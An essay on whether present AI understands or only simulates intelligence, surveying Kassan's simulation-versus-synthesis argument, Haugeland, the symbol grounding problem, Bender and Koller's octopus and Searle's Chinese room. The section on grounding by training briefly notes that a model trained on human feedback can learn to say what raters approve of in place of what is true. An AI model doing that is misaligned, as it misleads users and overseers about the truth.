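# Simulating intelligence and producing it: whether present AI understands or only reproduces outputs

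## Two meanings of "artificial"

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to machines that reason, use language, recognise what is in front of them and solve problems, and to the field of research that tries to build them. Since the field began, people have disagreed about whether such machines can be intelligent. Some hold that they can be, in the same sense as people. Others hold that they only produce what intelligence produces, such as a chess move, a diagnosis or a paragraph of prose, without being intelligent. Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the question more pressing because they produce passable work of nearly every kind that people do in writing.

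In 2017 the American magazine Skeptic printed both views in a special section on the dangers of AI. Matthew Graves sided with the machines, and Peter Kassan, whom Skeptic describes as a software programmer and technical writer, argued against them in *Artificial Intelligence: Simulation, Not Synthesis*. Kassan began with the word "artificial". He observed that artificial light is physically and functionally identical to natural light, while artificial grass resembles grass well enough for decoration or a football pitch but may lack some of its qualities. Synthesis, as with the light, means making a real instance of a thing by artificial means. Simulation, as with the grass, means reproducing some of a thing's features, such as its outputs, without necessarily making a real instance.

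Kassan accepts that simulations such as flight simulators and crash-test dummies are useful. For a beginner, a flight simulator has large advantages over a real aeroplane. But he thinks synthesis offers more. Chemists who can synthesise a natural drug can also make and test variants of it, and lasers can do things that sunlight can't. He complains that AI researchers set out to synthesise intelligence but have mostly ended up simulating it.

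Kassan's history is less reliable than the distinction, because it takes the field's founding proposal to have aimed clearly at synthesis. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote that proposal in 1955 for a workshop at Dartmouth College the next summer. It opens with the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". In *Will AI Succeed?*, a defence of AI, Rapaport (2022), a philosopher and computer scientist at Buffalo, compares this with a passage from the proposal's end, which sets the task of making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. By 1968 Minsky was asking for more than this, for machines that do things that would *require* intelligence if humans did them. The word "simulate" alone does not settle what the four men wanted, and they also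 promised machines that would use language and form concepts, which sounds like actual intelligence. Still, the field seems to have mixed the two aims from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* still mixes them, in a definition that covers both artificial persons and creatures that merely "appear to be persons" in suitable contexts.

### Haugeland's diamonds

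An illustration in Kassan's article shows simulated diamonds, which have "some but not all qualities" of diamond. The philosopher John Haugeland used the same comparison at least three decades earlier, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. A simulated diamond is leaded glass or cubic zirconia that sparkles in roughly the right way. A synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a laboratory. It is crystallised carbon and has the physical properties of a mined stone.

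Haugeland wanted to explain that AI research aimed to build genuine intelligence by artificial means, and he suggested "synthetic intelligence" as a more accurate name for it. Kassan uses the same contrast to deny that the field has succeeded. The two claims are compatible, since a field can aim for genuine intelligence and produce only an imitation. Rapaport agrees with Haugeland about the aim and thinks the right model for AI is a synthetic diamond rather than a paper flower, though he prefers the term "computational" intelligence to both "artificial" and "synthetic."

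The diamond comparison works because people agree on what makes something a diamond, so a gemmologist with the right instruments can settle whether a stone is carbon or zirconia. There is no such agreement about what makes something intelligent, so nobody can run an equivalent test, and much of the dispute is about what to test for.

A few years earlier, Haugeland (1981) had proposed an answer, or at least set out the one on which AI research rested. According to his paper *Semantic engines*, computational structure is what matters, whatever the material. His example was peg solitaire, in which a player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the jumped peg, until a single peg stands in the centre. He then described a game with two baskets and 33 dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral. All but one of the dominoes start in the first basket. A move takes three dominoes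 in sequence (B4, C4 and D4, say) and shifts each to the opposite basket, provided that the middle one and one of its neighbours are in the first basket and the remaining one is in the second. Although the games look unrelated, every position in one corresponds to exactly one position in the other, the starting positions match, and wherever a move is possible in one game the matching move is possible in the other. Haugeland calls such systems formally equivalent. Somebody who plays the domino game is playing the peg game, and it would be odd to say that they were only simulating it.

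If intelligence is like peg solitaire in this respect, a computer with the right structure is intelligent. A draft *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987) in McCarthy's files accepts this and treats the choice between electronics and brain chemistry as inessential. But Haugeland also pointed out that games of this kind are self-contained, so the weather and the economy make no difference to them, and that their pieces, considered purely as pieces, mean nothing. Thinking is usually about something outside the thinker, so an opponent can grant everything about the dominoes and deny that it carries over to thinking.

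Kassan's own example of light is ambiguous on the same point. An LED and the sun work in entirely different ways, but the light from both is real because the comparison is between the products, not their sources. Anyone who uses the example can fairly be asked whether intelligence is more like the light or the lamp.

### Three questions in one dispute

The argument over whether AI is "real" mixes three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether any machine could have general intelligence, the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. The second is whether any existing system has it. The third is whether present methods, mainly training large neural networks on a great deal of data, lead to it. Writers also differ on the level of ability required. Kassan uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean better than human-level ability, while the more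 common usage requires only human-level ability, so two people can agree about the facts and still give opposite answers.

Anyone who thinks present systems are intelligent must also think machine intelligence is possible, and anyone who thinks it impossible must deny that present systems have it or that current methods could lead to it. Most other combinations of views are open. A person can think that machine intelligence is possible, but that nothing yet built has it and current methods will not produce it. Kassan is close to this position. He concedes that creating intelligence artificially "isn't intrinsically impossible", unlike a perpetual motion machine, but suspects that it may be as good as impossible, like sending people to the surface of the sun, or merely very unlikely, like a lift from the ground to a satellite in geostationary orbit. He regards the products of AI as simulations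 and scorns the idea that engineers can reach the human level without understanding natural intelligence. Capitol Technology University's *What is Synthetic Intelligence?* gives the same answers in a more hopeful tone. It holds that a simulation of thinking is not thinking and that the race for human-like intelligence is folly, but that researchers who start from simpler forms may be able to create a genuine non-human intelligence.

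Kassan could agree that the brain is a physical object and that physical objects can therefore think, so this argument does not answer his complaint about existing programs. A chatbot's silly mistake, in turn, does not show that no machine could ever do better.

Whether a machine can be intelligent depends partly on what "machine" means. The University of Liverpool's *Brief Introduction to the Philosophy of AI* treats the question as hardly worth asking, because if materialism is true, and everything including minds consists of matter, then people are themselves intelligent machines made of molecules. This argument does not cover computers. Rapaport argues about computation specifically that nobody has yet given a generally accepted logical or mathematical reason why cognition should be beyond what an algorithm can do. A materialist might accept that people are machines and still doubt that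 a programmed computer could be intelligent. Rapaport's claim is also modest, since the lack of an impossibility proof does not show that anyone will succeed.

Kassan's article is old, and the systems he had in mind were the chess computer Deep Blue, software that looks for cancer in X-rays, self-driving cars and personal assistants. (He also credits Deep Blue with winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but that was Watson, another IBM system.) Each of these did one kind of job. The distinction behind his verdict still applies to language models, but extending the verdict itself to them would need further argument.

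### Two senses of "understanding"

People who say that a machine does not understand may mean either of two things. One is that it lacks understanding as competence, which is the ability to use a concept correctly in new cases because one's internal processing tracks what the concept is about. A child who understands debt can work out who owes whom after an unfamiliar series of loans by keeping track of who borrowed what. Another child might memorize the answers to twenty such puzzles and get all twenty right, but he does not meet the definition because his answers don't come from tracking the loans. Right answers are therefore evidence of competence but do not by themselves amount to it.

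Understanding as experience is the felt grasp of a meaning. It is what changes for a traveller when a garbled station announcement suddenly makes sense. It requires consciousness, meaning that there must be something it is like to be the one who understands.

People judge whether language models are sentient separately from whether they understand. Prospect's *can machines think* reports that few people believe the models are truly sentient, while some argue that they have a conceptual understanding of the world. Someone can hold both views without contradiction, just as they can hold the reverse about a newborn baby, that it feels a great deal but can solve almost no problems.

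Intelligence and consciousness therefore need separate arguments, and older writing on AI often slides from one to the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* defines its subject as the possession of intelligence, or the exercise of thought, by machines. An older version of the same article distinguishes "weak AI", the claim that machines can simulate human cognition, from "strong AI", the claim that they can have cognitive mental states. It then explains that the weak claim is harmless because a machine that merely simulates cognition need not have *conscious* mental states. A reader who misses the change from "cognitive" to "conscious" will take any doubt about machine consciousness for a doubt about machine intelligence.

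The evidence differs as well. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* cites both the philosopher David Chalmers, who has suggested that conscious machines may be possible before long, and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, who thinks they already exist. A better score on a mathematics test seems unlikely to settle their disagreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the moral stakes differ too, since only a rational being can be betrayed and some other harms require sentience.

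Some philosophers reject the separation and hold that nothing counts as understanding or intelligence unless someone experiences it. They may be right, but that premise needs its own defence, and scepticism about machines doesn't depend on it. For example, *AGI as Second Being* (2025) insists that simulation "never crosses into existence" however far it expands, but its conditions for real intelligence are that a system generate new structures, coordinate its reasons and keep an identity through time. It describes a scholar who has memorised correct answers but fails the coordination condition. On the other side, *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that an exchange with an AI is a real conversation because it organises and transforms what the participants say. The paper adds that this implies neither a human subject in the machine nor any authority for its output. A real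 conversation can still include fabrications, such as a reference that has every outward mark of scholarship but corresponds to no document.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The adjustable numbers start out random. During training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous stock of text, and the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program then shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction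 that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

This first stage rewards the reproduction of human output, which is very nearly the definition of simulation, but it doesn't determine how the network gets its predictions right. To continue a detective story plausibly, a network might rely on stock phrases, or it might keep some record of who was in the library at nine o'clock. Either method reduces the penalty for wrong predictions. No programmer chose between them, and nobody can tell which one the network uses by reading its billions of numbers. Rapaport calls this the "black box" problem and contrasts such networks with traditional programs, whose code programmers design completely and can read and understand.

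Developers then train the model further, using examples of good replies and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a scoring procedure rewards the successful attempts, such as a correct answer to an equation or a computer program that passes its tests. Training makes the steps in those attempts more probable. Models trained this way usually write out a long stretch of working before they answer. They still produce text by predicting one token at a time, but the phrase "just predicts the next word" no longer describes everything that the training rewards, because a solution can receive the highest score without resembling anything a person wrote.

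A deployed model seldom works alone. Developers train it to write requests in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries them out by searching the web, running a program or opening a file, then adds the result to the model's input. This software, together with the prompts and memory it supplies, is called the harness. When someone reports that a model has solved a problem, the model and its harness have usually solved it together, and a calculator in the harness may have done the arithmetic.

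## The case that AI reproduces the products of intelligence

Kassan's verdict on AI stayed the same between his first article on the subject for Skeptic and his latest, but his argument changed. In *A.I. Gone Awry* (2006), he argued mainly from what AI had failed to do. He called natural language "thus far an insurmountable barrier" and borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. If a committee denies a group a parade permit because they advocated violence, "they" refers to the group, but if the verb is changed to "feared", it refers to the committee. Kassan held that no program could work this out without extensive, perhaps unlimited, knowledge of the world. By July 2024, in *Chatbots and the Pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence*, he granted that ChatGPT can apparently converse plausibly on any topic, but objected that chatbots produce language without understanding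 any of it.

This is a stronger position, because a more fluent chatbot does not refute it. With the distinction from *Artificial Intelligence Simulation, Not Synthesis* added, the case runs as follows:

1. A system can reproduce the outputs of intelligence without being intelligent, as artificial grass can look like grass.
2. A chatbot produces its outputs by matching patterns in text. It has "neither syntax nor semantics, only statistics".
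3. Patterns among words do not connect any word to the thing it stands for, and a system without that connection understands nothing.
4. Whatever intelligence appears in the outputs belongs to the people who wrote the training text.
5. More convincing output is therefore only a better illusion, and better illusions bring a magician no nearer to real magic.

Kassan concludes that chatbots are a dead end on the way to general intelligence.

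Few people would deny that a machine can produce seemingly intelligent outputs without being intelligent. Kassan's example is the printer on a shop till, which prints a thank-you message for customers but is not grateful. It is harder to show that a chatbot is like the printer. Calling its method "statistics" is not enough, because the word describes what training rewards but not how the network achieves it. The case depends mostly on the claim that words related only to other words mean nothing, which Kassan supports with two demonstrations.

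### The coded sentence and the dictionary

He first prints a string of binary numbers:

100 000 010 000 111 000 101 000 110 000 011 001

The string of digits means nothing to him or to the reader. He then supplies a table in which 100 stands for "I", 010 for "am", 111 for "not", 101 for "just", 110 for "my" and 011 for "body", while 000 is a blank and 001 a full stop. The string now reads "I am not just my body", which has quite a different effect. He says the two versions are exactly equivalent in terms of a chatbot's programming.

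He is right about that. A language model receives its tokens as numbers, and if engineers shuffled the numbering before training, the finished model should work about as well. The meaning a reader finds in the decoded sentence comes from what the reader already knows. But Kassan shows only one sentence, and twelve groups of digits contain hardly any pattern. In a whole library of coded books, 100 would often come before 010, and the codes for "red" and "orange" would appear in similar contexts, because a code changes the labels but preserves the relations between them. A machine might learn a lot from those relations, but we can't tell from one short string whether what it learned would amount to meaning.

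Kassan examines the relations between words by trying to find out what "body" means from Merriam-Webster alone. A body is an organized physical substance. "Organized" means having a formal organization, and "organization" means the condition or manner of being organized, so the definitions are circular. "Physical" likewise leads to "material" and back. He adds that any word would do, and he is right because a dictionary contains a finite number of words. If it defines every word it uses, a reader who keeps looking up words from the latest definition must eventually reach one he has already looked up.

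People can still use dictionaries because they already know some words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), co-written by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, builds on this fact and examines how large that initial vocabulary must be. In a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad reports from his later work that about 1,000 words are enough to learn all the others through definitions. The circularity of definitions is therefore a problem only for a reader who starts without knowing any words. Kassan has to show that a chatbot starts this way and has no way of acquiring the first thousand words.

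### Harnad's problem and the octopus

Harnad described the general difficulty in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing in the world that it stands for. He asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, rather than meaning that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Kassan made a similar comparison in 2006, to learning a language from a dictionary without pictures.

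Harnad was writing about the symbolic programs of the time, which followed written rules for manipulating word-like symbols. He thought a system could solve the problem by tying its basic symbols to the shapes that objects project onto its senses, and to the features that mark out a category, such as what all horses visibly have in common. Neural networks seemed to him a good way to pick out such features.

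Language models are neural networks, but the ones trained only on text have no senses. They work with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Each token has one, and training adjusts it until words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how such a list could be about anything, since numbers related only to other numbers seem no better than symbols related only to other symbols. Harnad thinks that using vectors makes no difference. Vectors are symbols too, he writes, and a computer manipulates them without regard to what they mean, so they might as well be noughts and ones. Kassan makes the same point with the coded sentence.

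*Climbing towards NLU*, by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), contains the best-known version of the worry, a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Its replies may seem sensible to the castaways, but the octopus has never seen a coconut, and all it knows about the signal for "coconut" is how it relates to other signals.

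Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus does not grasp meaning and that it would eventually give itself away, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, which seems to count against the second conclusion. The comparison is inexact, because the octopus has read only two people's telegrams, while a language model has read a large part of the internet, where catapults are a familiar subject. Still, learning from text has turned out to support far more than the story suggests. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling, the castaways may never notice that the octopus is answering, which leaves the reader with only the intuition that the replies mean nothing to the octopus.

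### Words borrowed from people who have seen the world

Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near it. Their word still refers to uranium because they learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to people who have worked with uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model is one more link in such a chain. People wrote its training text, and the world they live in shaped what they wrote. The model depends on other people for its reference to uranium, as nearly everyone does.

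Harnad had already heard a version of this argument from a correspondent, who compared language models to blind people learning about colour from the sighted. In *Vector Grounding?* he agrees that people ground most of their words through other words. But blind people understand what others tell them about colour because they have grounded enough of their vocabulary in things they can touch, hear and do. A language model has no words grounded in this way, so its words have meaning only for its users, however much text it processes.

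This disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the model's "uranium" is about uranium regardless of who reads it, while Harnad asks whether it means anything *to the model*. The example shows that someone can refer to a thing he has never encountered, but not that someone who has never encountered anything can refer, because every person in the chain has encountered many things. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case.

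### What text contains

Kassan says that chatbots are trained without even an attempt to address what words refer to. That is true of the training procedure, but the training text contains a good deal of information about how the things that words refer to are related. For example, red is more like orange than like green. If people's use of colour words reflects this, even roughly, a network could recover some of the relations between colours without seeing any.

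Coelho Mollo and Millière collect experiments that suggest networks do. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave language models some colour words and their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen mixes, then asked for the codes of colours they had withheld. GPT-3, the largest model in the test, did well. They also typed out small grids in which the position of one character stood for a direction such as left or north. After a few labelled examples, GPT-3 could name directions in grids it had not seen, even when the researchers had rotated the whole layout, while smaller models could not. Liétard and colleagues (2021) predicted cities' coordinates from language models' representations of them with better than chance accuracy. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images and found that a linear mapping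 could convert one kind of representation into the other. The match improved as the models grew.

The web of words is therefore not arbitrary, despite the loop around "organized". But Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that a matching structure is enough for reference, because such matches are easy to find. The days of the week and the notes of a major scale both repeat in a fixed order of seven, but Tuesday does not stand for D. Something outside the structure has to determine what it represents.

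### Grounding by training

Their candidate comes from philosophical theories about how something inside a head can be about something outside it. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke can't be wrong about fire, as a representation could be, so it doesn't represent fire. According to these theories, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state *because* it carried that information. For example, natural selection kept certain cells in the visual cortex because they fire when there is an edge in view. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is in view.

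Text supplies the information, but the history is harder to establish, because next-token training rewards only a correct guess about the text, even when the text is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Workers rank several answers to the same prompt according to norms that typically include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If an internal state survives this process because it helps to produce true answers, its success depends on facts about the world, and a false answer is a failure even if it is a very likely piece of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some language models trained only on text may already meet both conditions.

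The weak point is the human judge, because workers reward what they believe, and a model can learn to say what they will approve of instead of what is true. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting under the later post, compares the model with a PID controller, a simple automatic regulator that can, for example, hold a temperature steady. He asks how the two differ, since engineers also choose the controller's internal states because they guide successful behaviour, and a human judges the success in both cases. Training that rewards a computer program for passing its tests depends less on anyone's opinion, but it covers only what a test can check.

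Philosophers have not settled the matter. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only reference connects a representation to the world, but holds that the grounding problem is still unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that reference will arise in a language model, "if at all", because human use of words has left traces in text that training can turn into stable numerical relations.

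Even proof that a language model's internal states are grounded wouldn't by itself show that the model understands. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have internal states with content and still lack a mind, understanding and consciousness. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reasonably asks what grounding is good for if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it would invalidate Kassan's inference from "trained on nothing but text" to "about nothing but text". Showing understanding as competence would still require evidence that the model uses those grounded states to get new cases right.

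### Cameras and robots

Kassan also objects that intelligence in nature belongs to animals, which have bodies and live somewhere. In his 2024 Skeptic article, he writes that animals seem to take for granted that space has three dimensions, that things persist and mostly change gradually, and that events have causes. They also know what things are good for, as people know that a door handle opens a door and will hold a hat. Much of this knowledge may be present at birth. A chatbot has no particular position in space or time, only "a timeless view from nowhere and everywhere".

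Many models now take images as well as text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding senses does not by itself solve the problem of reference. They imagine that scientists fit millions of babies with an implant that records everything they ever see, hear, feel and do, then train a network on these lifetimes of recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feeling of a kick. But it would still be predicting records of other people's lives, much as a language model predicts other people's sentences. It would have far more information about the world than a language model has, without having interacted with any of it. So if getting from records to reference is a problem for models trained on text, it is a problem for this network too.

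Robots deal with the world, and in 2006 Kassan allowed that they at least appear to address the symbol grounding problem. In 2024 he complained that robots were silent, that nobody had tried to put a chatbot into one, and that it was "entirely unclear" how anyone could. This was out of date when Skeptic printed it, because in 2022 Reed and colleagues had presented Gato, a single network that they trained on text, images, button presses and the forces in a robot's joints. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe newer systems of this type, Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which engineers train on combinations of pictures, language, readings of the robot's own posture and records of its movements.

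Much depends on how a robot's parts are connected. On this view, a language model that only passes instructions to a separate controller gains nothing from another component's movement. But in the newer systems, training preserves at least some internal states because they help the robot act successfully, which is much closer to how an animal's states get their content.

Harnad sets a higher standard. He thinks that a language model which was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it" if it could learn to recognise and handle the things its first thousand or so words refer to. Its abilities would also have to be indistinguishable from a person's over a lifetime. A robot that carries out spoken instructions falls far short of that. Even if a robot did succeed, that would not change the position of an ordinary chatbot.

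### Elbows, chess and yesterday's news

If a chatbot without a body can't grasp how bodies work, it ought to get questions about them wrong. Kassan tests this with a fact that everybody knows intuitively, that a person can't touch his left elbow with his left hand. ChatGPT-3 replied that he can, by crossing his arm over his chest, while ChatGPT-3.5 said that it was physically impossible. Kassan admits that the newer version "does a good deal better", but he draws no conclusion from the improvement. If the wrong answer is evidence that a model has no idea what an arm is, the right answer must be some evidence that a later one does, though weak evidence, since the question may have been in the newer model's training data.

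His chess example is better. He opened with his king's pawn, then made a series of odd moves, putting both knights on the edge of the board. ChatGPT-3 answered with four sensible moves, then tried to move a pawn from e7, although that pawn had left the square on the first turn. ChatGPT-3.5 did no better, announcing one reply to his opening move but displaying a board on which it had made two. ChatGPT-3's illegal move suggests that it was not keeping track of the pieces. Its four earlier moves are little evidence that it was, because they are standard developing moves that would be legal against almost any opening.

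Kassan takes this as a sign of what chatbots are by nature, but it may only reflect what those two versions had learned. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention networks that learned to predict legal moves in a board game and came to encode the position on the board, which affected their predictions. Evidently, a network that learns from a record of moves can also keep track of the pieces.

Other failures in the article come from missing equipment. On 18 July 2023, ChatGPT-3 gave the date as 8 November 2021, and ChatGPT-3.5 gave the correct date but could not say what had happened the day before. A harness that supplies a clock and a search engine fixes both problems, and nobody would call a person stupid for missing the news while in hospital. Robots were silent because they, too, lacked equipment.

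The grounding argument does not depend on whether an AI's answers are correct. According to the sceptic, an octopus that answered every question correctly would still mean nothing by its answers. The mistakes about elbows and chess do bear on another of Kassan's claims, that all attempts to give an AI a model of the world have failed. But the next version might not make those mistakes, and they would then no longer support the claim.

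He also reports more useful examples of failure, taken from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's book *Artificial Intelligence*. An image-recognition program identified a school bus as an ostrich, and patches of television static as a robin, a cheetah and a panda. Such mistakes suggest that the program's correct answers didn't depend on what buses and birds look like, though its users naturally assumed they did. A sceptic would need to find failures of this kind in chatbots to show that they lack competence.

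### Whose intelligence is it?

Kassan imagines a chatbot trained only on Wikipedia and asks why anyone would credit the intelligence to the chatbot rather than to the people who wrote the encyclopedia. He then adds a second encyclopedia, a third and three thousand more, and asks at what point the credit should pass from the authors to the machine.

How much credit a chatbot deserves depends on what it does with its encyclopedias, not on how many it has, so his argument is not as unanswerable as he means it to be. A medical student also gets nearly everything she knows from books that other people wrote. If she can only recite them, the credit belongs to the authors, but she earns some of it when she correctly diagnoses a patient whose combination of symptoms no book describes. Similarly, a chatbot that finds an answer in one of its three thousand encyclopedias has borrowed it, but one that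 combines facts from two of them to reach a correct conclusion found in neither has done something that none of the authors did.

This makes the premise an empirical claim, which could be true of some models and not others, or of the same model on some questions and not others. The only evidence Kassan offers for it is the way chatbots are built. He does show that ChatGPT will argue equally forcefully that it has genuine intelligence and that it doesn't, which is a good reason to ignore what it says about itself.

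### The magician

Kassan compares chatbots to conjuring tricks. However good the tricks become, the audience doesn't believe in magic, and nobody thinks that better tricks bring real magic any closer. By the same reasoning, Kassan argues, greater fluency is no reason to think that chatbots are getting closer to real intelligence.

Kassan has a plausible explanation of why people are fooled into seeing a mind in ChatGPT. People attribute thoughts and feelings to others almost from birth, and since the invention of writing they have done so on the evidence of sentences alone. ChatGPT's designers encourage this by having it speak in the first person. When Kassan replaces "I" with "ChatGPT" in one of its descriptions of itself, the result reads like a notice from the manufacturer. If people would see a mind behind fluent text whether or not one was there, their impression is poor evidence of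 a mind, though this doesn't show that there is nothing behind the text.

The analogy works because a trick differs from the event it imitates. When a conjuror appears to saw his assistant in half, nobody is cut, and an inspection of the box would expose the trick. But many products of intelligence survive inspection. A correct proof remains correct when a mathematician checks every line, and a computer program that sorts a list really does sort it. To call these products illusions, Kassan has to assume that intelligence is something further, separable from everything it does, as real sawing is separable from the appearance of sawing.

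If understanding means a felt grasp of meaning, a machine could perform perfectly and lack it. But in the same article, Kassan defines intelligence as a general ability "to deal flexibly and creatively with novel, challenging situations". A machine that could do this would be intelligent by his definition, and progress towards doing it would be progress towards intelligence. Flight, which he brought up in 2017 as the favourite comparison of "engineering triumphalists", shows how such progress differs from better simulation. A flight simulator stays on the ground however much it improves, whereas better gliders were a step towards the aeroplane even though they didn't flap their wings.

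The analogy still partly applies to competence, because right answers alone don't show how anyone reached them. Finding out requires asking new questions or going backstage, and Kassan says that nobody can go backstage with a chatbot. He describes GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, asks the reader to imagine tracing one reply through them by hand, and concludes that chatbots "can only be regarded as oracles". But he also says that their outputs are purely the result of pattern-matching, which he can't be sure of if nobody has been able to look at how they are produced.

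## The argument that running a program never produces a mind

Much of Kassan's evidence would disappear if chatbots stopped making mistakes. An older sceptical argument, from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), avoids this weakness by assuming that the machine makes no mistakes. Searle, an American philosopher, was attacking what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them. He did not object to weak AI, which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind.

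### The Chinese room

Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but most people would say he didn't, because they know how restaurants work. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained "scripts", stored outlines of what normally happens in places like restaurants.

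Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a script, a story and some questions, all in Chinese, and a set of rules in English. He doesn't know that the Chinese papers are a script, a story and questions. The rules tell him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which ones to hand back. People outside take these symbols as answers to the questions, and the rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he understands. From outside, the two sets of answers look equally good, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese.

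The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run a program for Chinese without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The word "thereby" makes strong AI the claim that the program is enough for understanding, whatever runs it. A single system that ran the program without understanding would therefore refute strong AI.

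Searle says the man in the room is missing semantics, which is what the symbols mean. Understanding needs semantics, but a program consists only of syntax, rules for handling symbols according to their form. A computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals?" will print "4" without knowing that "4" means 4. The meaning is in the minds of the people who wrote the program and those who read the output. Harnad later asked what could connect symbols to the world, but Searle claims that no program could do it alone.

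### Why a better program makes no difference

Searle says his argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's programs. The man in the room could follow any program, and his answers in the story are already perfect. The argument also applies to language models. Nobody wrote their rules by hand, but running one is still arithmetic, which a person with enough time and paper could do without knowing what the numbers stood for. So if Searle is right, no improvement in a chatbot's performance could show that its program gives it understanding. A chatbot's mistake about elbows doesn't support him either, so his argument has to be judged on its reasoning.

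Searle makes a similar point by contrasting simulation with duplication, a distinction close to the one between simulation and synthesis. A computer simulation of a five-alarm fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulated rainstorm doesn't drench anyone. Simulating every flame and raindrop wouldn't change this. He asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

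Searle's examples don't prove that understanding is like fire. When a computer works out a sum, it produces a real answer. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role, think that understanding is more like the sum than the fire.

Searle accepts that machines can think. People are machines that think, he says, and an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. He thinks a different chemistry could perhaps also work, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. When critics replied that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal powers thinking requires, he didn't object to the prediction but said it changed the subject, because strong AI was a claim about programs. He was arguing only that running the right program is not enough to make a machine understand.

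### The systems reply

The most common reply is that the man understands no Chinese, but the whole system does. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Haugeland, who thought that playing his domino game was really playing peg solitaire, was one of many philosophers who made this reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

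Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics respond that he would contain two subsystems, one for each language. Searle says they would be nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle".

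Searle's answer, that the system can't understand Chinese because it is just a part of a man who doesn't, is too quick. A part can have properties that the whole lacks, as when a large house has small rooms. If memorising the rules did create a second mind, the man might know nothing about it. Someone who asked him in English whether he understood Chinese would be told "no", and someone who asked in Chinese would presumably get a fluent "yes". The "no" would show only that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese, and the "yes" would prove little, since the rules would produce it whether or not anything understood the question.

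Searle also warns that the systems reply would imply that his stomach understands, because an observer can describe digestion as information processing and match it to some program. But the Chinese room differs from a stomach because people outside the room can learn things from it that they didn't already know. To get answers about hamburgers from a stomach, the observer would have to work them out himself and build them into his description of its states.

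None of this shows that the system understands. Searle rightly objects that his critics can't assume it does because it gives the right answers, when he is questioning whether right answers are enough. But his thought experiment establishes only that someone can run a program without gaining the understanding its answers suggest, which leaves open whether anything else in the room understands.

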